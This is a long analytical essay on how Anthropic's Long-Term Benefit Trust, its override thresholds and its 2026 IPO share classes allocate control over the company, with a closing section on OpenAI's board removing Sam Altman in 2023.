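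The Trust is better suited to longer-term questions, such as who should lead the company and what the board should reward its leaders for. For example, Anthropic said the Trust could ensure that leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, rather than caring most about being first to market. Directors who know the trustees can replace them may also act before anyone asks. But that influence depends on the trustees keeping their power when stockholders dislike how they use it.

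### The votes that can override the trustees

Anthropic did not say in 2023 how large a supermajority stockholders would need to override the trustees. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in 2024 and quoted the override clauses in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

The charter calls the required vote the "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders can reach it through separate votes in three groups, all of which must agree, or through one combined vote. Both routes became harder in November 2025, a year after the Final Phase-In Date.

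| Route | Shares that vote | Required before November 2025 | Required from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate votes | Founders' voting common stock | A majority | At least 75% |
| | Series A preferred stock | A majority | At least 50% |
| | Other voting preferred stock | A majority | At least 75% |
| Combined vote | All shares with a general vote | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock, and Anthropic sold its Series A preferred shares in 2021. The combined vote excludes non-voting preferred stock and "any voting power attributable to the Class T Common Stock", so the trustees cannot vote against an override. The Series A requirement became slightly easier to meet in November 2025, when it changed from a majority to 50%, so exactly half is now enough.

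Stockholders can also change the arrangement by agreement with the trustees. Early on, the directors and trustees could change it without the stockholders, but Morley and colleagues explain that this option ended when the trustees gained the power to elect a board majority. Without that cutoff, the trustees could elect directors and then agree with them to enlarge the Trust's powers.

### An invented share register

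Whether a given stockholder can protect the Trust depends on how many shares that person holds and of which kind. Suppose a company with these rules has 100 million votes, not counting the Trust's:

| Holder | Kind of share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest founder | Founders' common | 8 million |
| Other founders | Founders' common | 22 million |
| Employees | Other common | 10 million |
| Lead Series A investor | Series A preferred | 8 million |
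| Other Series A investors | Series A preferred | 7 million |
| Largest later investor | Other preferred | 12 million |
| Remaining later investors | Other preferred | 33 million |

Suppose someone proposes to strip the trustees of their power to elect directors. The next table gives the result if the holders on the left refuse and everyone else votes for it. The percentages are the share of the combined vote in favor.

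| Who refuses | Separate votes, before November 2025 | Combined vote, 75% needed | Separate votes, from November 2025 | Combined vote, 85% needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the founders | Fail | Fails (70%) | Fail | Fails (70%) |
| Largest founder | Pass | Passes (92%) | Fail | Passes (92%) |
| Employees | Pass | Passes (90%) | Pass | Passes (90%) |
| Lead Series A investor | Fail | Passes (92%) | Fail | Passes (92%) |
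| Largest later investor | Pass | Passes (88%) | Fail | Passes (88%) |
| Largest founder and employees | Pass | Passes (82%) | Fail | Fails (82%) |
| Lead Series A investor and largest later investor | Fail | Passes (80%) | Fail | Fails (80%) |

Stockholders can override the Trust through either the separate votes or the combined vote, so a group can protect the Trust only if it can block both. The lead Series A investor can always block the separate votes because it holds more than half of the Series A shares, but the other holders have 92% of the combined vote, which is enough to override the Trust without this investor. Of the groups in the table, only the founders acting together could protect the Trust under the earlier thresholds. Two more alliances can do so under the later thresholds. Employees alone cannot protect it under either set, because their common stock does not count in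 any of the separate votes and their 10% is too small to block a combined vote.

The 85% figure overstates how safe the Trust is. In this example, the separate votes could succeed from November 2025 with as few as 63.75 million of the 100 million votes: 22.5 million from the founders, 7.5 million from Series A investors and 33.75 million from later investors. Before that date, just over 45 million votes, less than half the total, would have been enough.

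With 30% of the combined vote, the founders can block any change but need investors' help to make one. Their position would weaken as the company sold more shares, and if they fell to 14%, everyone else could override the Trust without them. The Trust therefore restrains founders and investors fairly well when they disagree, but it is least secure when a very profitable model gives both a reason to override it.

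Anthropic's actual share register was not public when Stein-Perlman wrote. He tried to reconstruct it but gave up, partly because only some Series C shares carried votes. He also pointed out that the company might be able to create or transfer voting power, which could change the result even if the thresholds stayed the same.

While Anthropic was private, a hostile buyer could not quietly collect enough shares to reach the threshold. Anthropic (2026) warned investors in February that any transfer of its stock without the board's approval was void. This restriction did not stop existing stockholders from reaching the threshold by acting together.

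### The directors' part in an override

Amending the Class T provisions, or the article that protects them, required approval from at least 75% of the directors as well as a stockholder vote. That means four directors on a five-member board or six on a seven-member board, so any two directors can block a change in either case. Once the Trust has elected a majority of the board, stockholders cannot take away its charter powers unless most of the directors it elected agree. The trustees could try to replace those directors before the vote.

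This protection is much stronger than Anthropic's description suggests, and it is hard to reconcile with a "failsafe" that works without the trustees' consent. Stein-Perlman found the mismatch odd. He was even more puzzled by another clause, which seemed to forbid Anthropic from disempowering the holder of the Class T shares for as long as those shares exist, possibly forever, though he called this reading crazy. He had also worried that Anthropic might get around the Trust by rewriting the separate article on who elects the board, but he concluded that the same clause prevents this.

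One possible explanation he suggested is that the failsafe applies to a different document, the Trust Agreement, which governs the Trust itself and which Anthropic had not published. Morley and colleagues write that the agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the company and the Trust have the same amendment procedures. They list a stockholder supermajority as sufficient to amend them and do not mention the directors.

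If stockholders can amend the Trust Agreement without the board, they might be able to change who exercises the Class T rights without changing the rights themselves. For example, they could rewrite the method for choosing trustees so that a group friendlier to them holds the Class T shares. Nobody has shown that the agreement permits this, but the charter alone is not enough to rule it out.

### The directors the Trust elected

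Anthropic planned for the Trust to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023. In May 2024 it announced that the Trust had elected Jay Kreps, a software executive. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board.

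| Date | What the charter allowed the Trust to elect | What the Trust had done |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | One director | Elected nobody |
| May 2024 | One director | Elected Kreps |
| July 2024 | Two directors | Only Kreps |
| November 2024 | A majority | Only Kreps |
| May 2025 | A majority | Added Hastings |
| April 2026 | A majority | Reached a majority with Narasimhan, according to Anthropic |

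The Trust therefore took about seventeen months to use a power it had held since November 2024. Anthropic had promised a Trust-elected board majority within four years of creating the Class T shares, and it met that deadline about a year early. But the company's funding had moved the date forward, on Anthropic's theory that a larger company needs stronger checks. Because the Trust waited, the earlier date had no effect.

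The best defense of the Trust's delay in electing directors is that suitable people were hard to find and that an unused right can still influence a board that knows the trustees might use it at any time. But the delay also weakened the protection against charter amendments, which depended on the Trust having directors in place. Blocking an amendment on a full board of five required two Trust-elected directors, and the Trust had only one until May 2025, when the lower stockholder thresholds still applied.

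It is not entirely clear whom Anthropic counted in the April 2026 majority. The seven directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Kreps, Hastings, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official who had joined in February. Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the Trust's record in August 2026, noticed that the announcement of Liddell's appointment did not attribute it to the Trust, unlike those for Kreps and Hastings. He first inferred that the Trust had appointed Liddell anyway, but after an exchange with Stein-Perlman he thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

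If so, the majority included a co-founder who is the chief executive's sister and works for him. The trustees could presumably still remove her from the board. But she would be unlikely to vote against management, and stockholders skeptical of the Trust would have little reason to fear her.

The Trust-elected majority lasted less than six weeks. Kreps left the board on May 22, 2026, which by Kingston's count left three directors elected by the Trust and three by stockholders. Kingston had found no timetable for a replacement. A tied vote can still block a charter amendment, but it cannot overrule the chief executive.

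### The trustees who came and went

Only one of the five original trustees, the chair Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving in October 2026.

| Trustee | Position when appointed | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
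| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, the charity Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, the charity Effective Ventures US | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 |
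| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist, Harvard University | October 2026 | Still serving |

The Trust's whole power lies in making appointments, but it had trouble filling its own seats. On this record, it has not had all five members since Matheny left at the end of 2023, and it had three from April 2024 until Fontaine arrived more than a year later. During that period it first became entitled to elect a second and a third director. The three members were busy with other jobs and may simply have been slow, and nothing public suggests that management held them back.

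The trustees' expertise has changed too. In 2024, Stein-Perlman worried that the Trust had not replaced its two AI safety experts, Matheny and Christiano, after they left. Anthropic emphasized Fontaine's national security experience when it announced his appointment. Anthropic (2026) introduced Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, as an authority on law, government and international affairs, and thanked the departing trustees, Bahl and Robinson. Anthropic presented Bernanke as the central banker who steered the United States through the 2008 financial crisis.

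By August, Kingston thought the Trust was well placed to consider foreign policy and economic disruption, but less well placed to consider the danger of people losing control of AI systems. He noted, however, that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Stubbs later brought scientific experience to the Trust, although his research is on dark energy.

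The trustees choose directors and don't test models, so a good judge of people might do better than an expert on neural networks. But to tell whether a board is ignoring a technical danger, trustees have to understand the warning or know whom to ask.

Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* reports that Cuéllar left the Trust after about seven months to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, and would report to Daniela Amodei. A rule against owning shares does not remove a trustee's financial interest if the trustee can go straight to a senior post at the company. There is no evidence that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic in the hope of a job. The 2023 descriptions of the Trust do not mention a waiting period before trustees can join the company, which would be easy to add.

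After Stubbs joined, one seat was still empty, the one Cuéllar had left (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

### Is the Trust powerless?

Before he obtained the charter, Stein-Perlman had suggested that the Trust might have no real power over stockholders, largely because of what Anthropic had kept private. The company praised the Trust as a check on commercial pressure but withheld the thresholds for overriding it and the agreement that governs it. He argued that if the terms were strong, Anthropic had little reason not to publish them and would have made its claim more convincing by doing so, so the secrecy was some evidence that the terms were weak.

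That inference was reasonable, though not very strong. Private companies seldom publish their agreements with investors, and a lawyer might advise against it even if the terms are good. When Stein-Perlman read the charter, he found no major problem and called this a small update in Anthropic's favor. He later tentatively judged the thresholds quite reasonable. He still wanted the company to publish the Trust Agreement, or at least to let an independent person read it and report any serious concerns.

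He had also worried that the company and its stockholders could control the trustees through their right to enforce the Trust in court. Someone independent of Anthropic told him that this kind of provision is normal in Delaware and matters only if trustees break the rules. He had not verified this, but it fits what Delaware law requires of any purpose trust.

Even so, it is impossible to judge the trustees' legal exposure without knowing the rules that bind them. Their stated purpose is to see that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with care for those it affects. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post asked whether this gives them a positive duty to make sure the company is profitable. If it does, a stockholder could argue in court that trustees who chose very cautious directors had neglected that duty. The same reader asked whether a separate voting agreement among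 stockholders might let somebody direct how the Trust votes its shares, but the answer was not in the charter.

The override could restrain the trustees even if nobody ever uses it. Trustees who believe that stockholders would respond to a bold decision by abolishing the Trust may decide that a compromise does more good. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from three years without a public conflict whether management behaved well or the trustees avoided testing their power.

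Morley and colleagues defend the override as protection against the trustees, who choose their own successors and answer to no voters. If no one outside could intervene, a few people could control the board of one of the world's most valuable companies indefinitely, even if they became incompetent or started to serve a private cause. Anthropic added that few people get such a design right at the first attempt. It raised the thresholds for an override over time because it expected to need fewer corrections as it gained experience, and expected the stakes to grow.

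Some remedy for bad trustees is necessary, but stockholders can change the Trust's powers without showing that the trustees did anything wrong. They can do this when trustees neglect their work, but also when trustees do what Anthropic created the Trust to do and protect the public at the stockholders' expense. A narrower rule could have let a court remove trustees for misconduct, or required a public official to agree before stockholders changed the Trust's powers. Either would have made it slower to correct an honest design mistake, which Anthropic evidently cared a good deal about being able to do.

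The Next Web describes skeptics who doubt that such structures constrain companies much in practice, and who cite how quickly OpenAI's board gave way in 2023. Supporters reply that trustees without a financial stake are better than no check, and that ignoring well-known trustees is more embarrassing for a company. If Bernanke resigned in protest, it would certainly make the news. But that influence comes from his reputation, and he would have much of it as an outside adviser with no shares.

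Under the charter's 2024 terms, a determined group of trustees with a working majority on the board could replace the company's leadership, and stockholders would struggle to stop them by amending the charter. It remained unclear whether the Trust Agreement gave stockholders another way to stop them, and whether the trustees would ever be that determined. Kingston expected the public offering to force Anthropic to reveal much more about the structure, and thought the company would probably change it first. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the October prospectus set out a new arrangement in which the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

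## The founders' and employees' votes in Anthropic's 2026 share structure

Anthropic published the new arrangement on October 26, 2026, in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust keeps its power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Founder LLC, a new company whose members are the seven co-founders, gets 50.1% of the vote on anything that goes to stockholders as a whole, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose.

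| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | All general matters, one vote per share, together 49.9% | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC (a single share) | All general matters, with 50.1% | None |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
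| T | The Trust (a single share) | The election and removal of most directors | None |

Before this plan, Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan, who said it would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The company asked its existing stockholders to approve the plan in September, and The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) describes it as closely modeled on the one at Palantir, a data-analysis company. Extra votes for founders are common in the industry. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.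 Probably few of them also had a trust that elected most of the board.

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the offering had closed. The announcement does not mention the charter, but Anthropic had planned to issue the Class F share immediately before closing and to authorize Class E on closing, so the new charter should have been in force since the closing. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus, describes the same division of power between the founders and the Trust.

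### How four founders can direct a majority of the vote

The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann is not a member, though he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder. Each member has one vote, so any four can direct the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela therefore need only two more votes to direct it. Some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority, according to Libnanews.

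The charter resets the weight of the Class F share for each vote, so issuing new stock never dilutes it. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

The founders' share of the company is much smaller than their share of the vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder as holding between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares as of September 30, including certain stock options, for a total of about 1.70 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts this at about 10% of the company. That fits another figure from Lichtenberg: the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund are about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares overall.

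On that total, four founders own under 6% of Anthropic and can direct 50.1% of the general vote. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would bring the four down to little more than 1%. The number of people needed also falls as founders leave:

| Founders left in Founder LLC | Votes that make a majority | Share of the company those founders own | Share after each gives away 80% |
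|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 6 | 4 | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 or 4 | 3 | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.9% | 0.6% |

These percentages are estimates that use the average founder's holding and ignore later sales and new shares. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, which would be worth nearly $2 billion at the offering price. The sale did not reduce Founder LLC's 50.1%.

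The founders also vote their Class A shares as individuals. If all seven vote the same way, their votes add about five percentage points to the 50.1%, and probably somewhat more, because the Class N shares do not vote.

If the founders cannot form a majority, Founder LLC must generally split its vote in the same proportions as the Class A votes, subject to a quorum. For example, if three founders favor selling the company, three oppose it and one abstains, and Class A holders vote 60% to 40% for the sale, the Class F vote also divides 60% to 40%, so the sale gets 60% of the total. Investors therefore decide the outcome when the founders are split, and three founders who want to turn down a lucrative deal on safety grounds would have to persuade either a fourth founder or enough of the investors.

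### What the founders cannot do alone

The executives and the board make most safety decisions without putting them to the stockholders. If the board keeps seven seats, the Trust fills four, and Founder LLC can decide who fills the other three. The founders therefore cannot use the Class F share to replace the directors the Trust elects.

The Trust has this advantage only while it keeps its seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the charter that Anthropic amended in September, before the offering. The charter gave the Trust four board seats, common stockholders two and preferred stockholders one. One of the Trust's seats had been empty since Jay Kreps left in May. If the six remaining directors split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break the tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. By leaving the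 seat empty for several months, the trustees had therefore given him the deciding vote in such a tie between their three directors and the other three.

The same post helps explain the Trust-appointed majority that Anthropic announced in April. Loops infers by elimination that the Trust appointed Chris Liddell, because the Amodeis held the common seats and Yasmin Razavi held the preferred one. The Trust's four directors in April would then have been Liddell, Kreps, Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan. This explanation is simpler than Kingston's suggestion that Anthropic had counted Daniela Amodei toward the majority.

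A bare majority of the general vote is not normally enough to abolish the Trust's rights, because the directors must first propose the amendment and the Class T share carries a separate vote on changes that would harm it. But neither requirement applies if the charter already contains a clause ending those rights when certain other stockholders vote to end them. How secure the Trust is against the people who run the company depends on whether Anthropic's charter has such a clause.

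### Who can now overrule the Trust

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concluded from the prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust, but his list of takeaways omits the percentages. Libnanews mentions that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment but does not specify them. In the prospectus summary, Anthropic says only that Class E shares can vote on "certain limited matters". The size of the employees' vote that an override needs, and whether any directors or other stockholders must also agree, are therefore unconfirmed.

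The design of Class E makes his reading plausible. The employees' shares carry no economic rights, and co-founders cannot receive them. Founder LLC already has a majority on ordinary questions, so it would not need the employees' votes for those. A separate class for employees makes most sense if Anthropic wanted someone besides the founders to agree to an unusual decision, and changing the Trust's powers is an obvious candidate.

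If Mowshowitz is right, the change since the earlier charters is large:

| Charter | Who had to agree to take away the Trust's powers | Position of outside investors |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 charter, with its thresholds from November 2025 | Holders of 85% of the combined vote, or the required majorities in three separate groups; also 75% of the directors for a charter amendment | Could block an override if they held enough shares |
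| September 2026, as loops reads it | The Trust and supermajorities of several classes, to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock | Could block a conversion if they held enough shares |
| November 2026, as Mowshowitz reads it | The founders and the employees together | Not needed for an override, and unable to force one |

loops found no clause in the September charter that let other stockholders override the Trust, and reasoned that any such power must be in the unpublished Trust Agreement. According to a paper that Fortune (2026) had covered in June, Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's, but a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. These two accounts would be consistent if the termination clause was in the Trust Agreement. loops also found references to an unpublished Voting Agreement, which might restrict how the trustees choose directors, and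 hoped that the offering would force Anthropic to publish both documents.

Under the 2024 terms, a large investor who thought a strict board was good for the company's reputation could have refused to vote for an override. On Mowshowitz's reading, the new rule removes investors from the decision. Those who dislike a cautious board could no longer threaten the trustees, but founders who want an override would no longer need support from anyone outside the company.

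The two rules, an 85% threshold and the agreement of two groups, are harder to compare by counting votes, because the strictness of the second depends on whether either group would refuse. The founders are few, have worked together for years and mostly want the same things, so its strictness would depend mostly on the employees' independence.

### How much the employees' vote protects

Employees are in some ways well suited to hold a veto. They know the models better than any stockholder does, and many joined because of Anthropic's views on safety. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic allots Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity. An employee who has given up most of their stock has less to gain personally from an early release.

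But because votes are proportional to pledged shares, a small group of early employees could hold most of them. Suppose that 100 early employees have each pledged 500,000 shares, 5,000 later ones have each pledged 2,000, and each pledged share brings one Class E vote. The early group, about 2% of the staff, would then hold 50 million of the 60 million votes, or 83%. The real figures may be less lopsided, but at a company whose value has grown this quickly, the early employees probably had many more shares to pledge. They have probably also worked with the founders longest.

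People who pledge to donate their Anthropic stock still have an interest in its price, because a higher price would let them fund more malaria nets or AI safety research. This motive is more admirable than personal profit, but it could tempt them in the same direction.

As managers, the founders can also explain their case at company meetings, promote employees who agree and make work unpleasant for those who don't. Trustees meet the staff rarely, if at all. Employees might well side with a popular chief executive in a fight over his dismissal, as most of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023.

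Still, the employees' vote makes the Trust safer than it would be if the founders could overrule it alone. Four founders would have to make their case to hundreds or thousands of people, some of whom would object publicly. Class E therefore makes removal harder by requiring employees' consent and a good deal of disclosure. How much it delays removal depends on how quickly the company can call a vote.

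### What happens when the founders leave

The Class F share has no fixed expiry date. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic redeems both the Class F and the Class E shares without payment when the transition ends. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

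Three committed founders could in principle keep it going for decades. They would not need to keep most of their Anthropic stock, since a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say, according to Lichtenberg. The rules on who counts as a continuing member also matter. If dismissal from the company ended a founder's membership, a Trust-controlled board could start the 90 days by dismissing five of the seven founders. If it didn't, founders who had lost their jobs could keep electing some of the directors.

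After Class F ends, Class A holders choose the directors whom the Trust does not elect. The Trust keeps its rights if it still holds the Class T share, which does not expire. The Trust would be strongest after the people who created it had left, because the employees' votes will also have ended by then and the override that Mowshowitz describes would no longer work in that form.

That makes the choice of trustees more important. Christopher Stubbs, the newest trustee, is an astronomer who also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security. Mowshowitz still thinks the Trust looks like a good body for overseeing a company, but less so for overseeing the safety of AI.

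The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that when Class F ends, the board will also divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. Companies once widely used these staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since moved to annual elections, which make directors more responsive to stockholders.

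As long as the Trust elects most of the directors, a buyer of every Class A share could not take over the board. Staggered terms would help most if the Trust lost its share. Anthropic has also planned for that case. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose even if someone who did not care about the mission held the Class T share. This protection is much weaker than an independent trust because few people could enforce it.

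### The board's committees

Nasdaq, the exchange where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to oversee director nominations. It exempts any "controlled company", in which one holder has more than half of the votes for directors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* explains that Anthropic qualifies because the Trust has the right to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee.

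Anthropic set up the Trust to make its board more independent of management, yet the Trust's power now lets the company's president sit on a committee that Nasdaq's usual rules would bar her from. The practical harm is probably small, because Founder LLC can elect its preferred candidates to the other seats whatever the committee recommends, and the trustees can choose their own directors. But the committee also helps set the board's working rules, which can affect what directors see and when, so an independent committee would have been useful.

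Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee, whose members were Narasimhan and Liddell when the company filed. Neither man made his career in AI safety, but Narasimhan knows from running a drug company what it costs to hold back a product until the tests are finished. If loops is right about Liddell, the Trust appointed both men, so the trustees could replace them if they stopped asking hard questions.

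A Delaware board normally decides a committee's powers and members, and can change both by an ordinary vote. Unless the charter gives the safety and risk committee its own powers, the committee is no more secure than Anthropic's scaling policy. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), by contrast, can halt a release under an agreement with a public official.

### Insulation from investors, or concentration of power

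Anthropic defends the structure as a way to keep investors from pushing it off its mission. It tells them in the prospectus that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and that the company's decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests. NDTV Profit mentions a related warning that the company may delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its public benefit. Investors who bought shares after reading these warnings have little cause to complain if the company acts this way.

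There is a good case for this arrangement. Ordinary stockholders in a company worth over a trillion dollars include pension funds and traders who may never think about a model's dangers. A hostile bidder could offer them a high price and promise to cut the safety budget, but Founder LLC can refuse. Its members have also stayed together for more than five years after leaving OpenAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this group of seven with SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds the power alone. An Anthropic founder who wanted to drop a safety rule for a bad reason would have to answer to colleagues.

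However, investors sometimes want more safety. The Straits Times cites Meta, which for years resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject. A similar proposal at Anthropic could not pass if four founders opposed it, even if every other stockholder supported it.

Votes are not the only source of financial pressure on the founders. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to computing power. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about thirteen years of sales. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought non-voting Class N shares alongside the offering. They cannot vote against a cautious decision, but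 they also supply computing power. Commitments that large give the chief executive a strong reason to release the next model on time, even if no stockholder can remove him.

Much also depends on how the founders want to use their freedom. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, on the theory that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will welcome outside evaluators but won't slow down on its own, and he thinks the company plays down how much it would give up for safety. The prospectus doesn't commit the founders to use their protection from investors for anything investors would dislike. However, lawyers write a prospectus partly to avoid lawsuits, so it is unlikely to contain bold promises.

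The structure is strong when the founders are more careful than the investors, but much weaker when the founders want to go ahead and the safety review is in their way. Dario Amodei makes the final decision on a release together with an officer who works for the company, and Daniela Amodei chairs the board. The two of them and two other founders can direct the Class F share. On Mowshowitz's reading, those four would then need only the employees' support to overrule the trustees. The new charter gives more votes than before to the people a safety review most needs to restrain.

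If all four of their directors were in place and willing, the trustees could still have the board replace the chief executive before the founders organized an override. They would then have to convince the staff that they had been right, possibly while the share price was falling and without being able to reveal what was wrong with the model.

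## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the removal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday, November 17, 2023. By late the next Tuesday, it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were giving up their seats. Their legal right to dismiss him was never in serious doubt, and no stockholder vote or court ruling had overturned their decision.

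### The structure in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital. It capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Someone who put in $10 million could still receive $1 billion, so the cap did little to weaken early investors' interest in profit. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, OpenAI could also reinvest all its profits until it achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's directors would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's license covered only technology developed before then.

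Microsoft had invested $13 billion and owned 49% of the for-profit subsidiary, as Digital Planet's *OpenAI is a nonprofit corporate hybrid* explains, but investors had no right to board seats. Investors and employees had signed an agreement that made the business subject to the nonprofit's board and charitable purpose. Fortune (2023) quoted the line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" from the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's certificate of incorporation.

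On paper, few technology companies had a stronger check on management than OpenAI. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive, the independent directors held no equity, and stockholders could not override the board with a supermajority vote. Altman said in a June 2023 interview that the board could fire him and that this was important.

But the protection still depended on how the directors exercised their duties, as *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* points out. It also depended on OpenAI's researchers and Microsoft, who owed the mission no such duty. The researchers could resign at any time, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, could hire them.

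### How the directors reached their decision

The board had six members that November. Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both president and chairman, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three other directors had left that year without being replaced, so four votes made a majority. The bylaws let a majority remove a director without warning or a formal meeting.

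Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, posted on LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam." The independent directors asked him for supporting evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. Its first page accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of pitting his executives against one another. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear."

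Toner's own seat had been in question shortly before. In October she had published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought it was close to obviously inappropriate for a director to do this, discussed her position with Altman, and at one point supported removing her. A month later, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

### From Friday to Tuesday

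On Friday, November 17, the directors told Altman he was fired, minutes before they announced it. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. The directors gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay on as president, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three others were leaving too, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

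On Saturday, November 18, OpenAI's leaders wanted Altman back, and the directors agreed in principle to resign but let a deadline to do so pass. Over the weekend, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei in which Anthropic was excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the merger, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and the talks ended very quickly.

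On Sunday, November 19, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated, and Murati pushed for their return. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. The signers included Sutskever, who publicly apologized for his part in the dismissal.

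Shear had threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On the night of Tuesday, November 21, the two sides reached a deal. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

### Where the pressure came from

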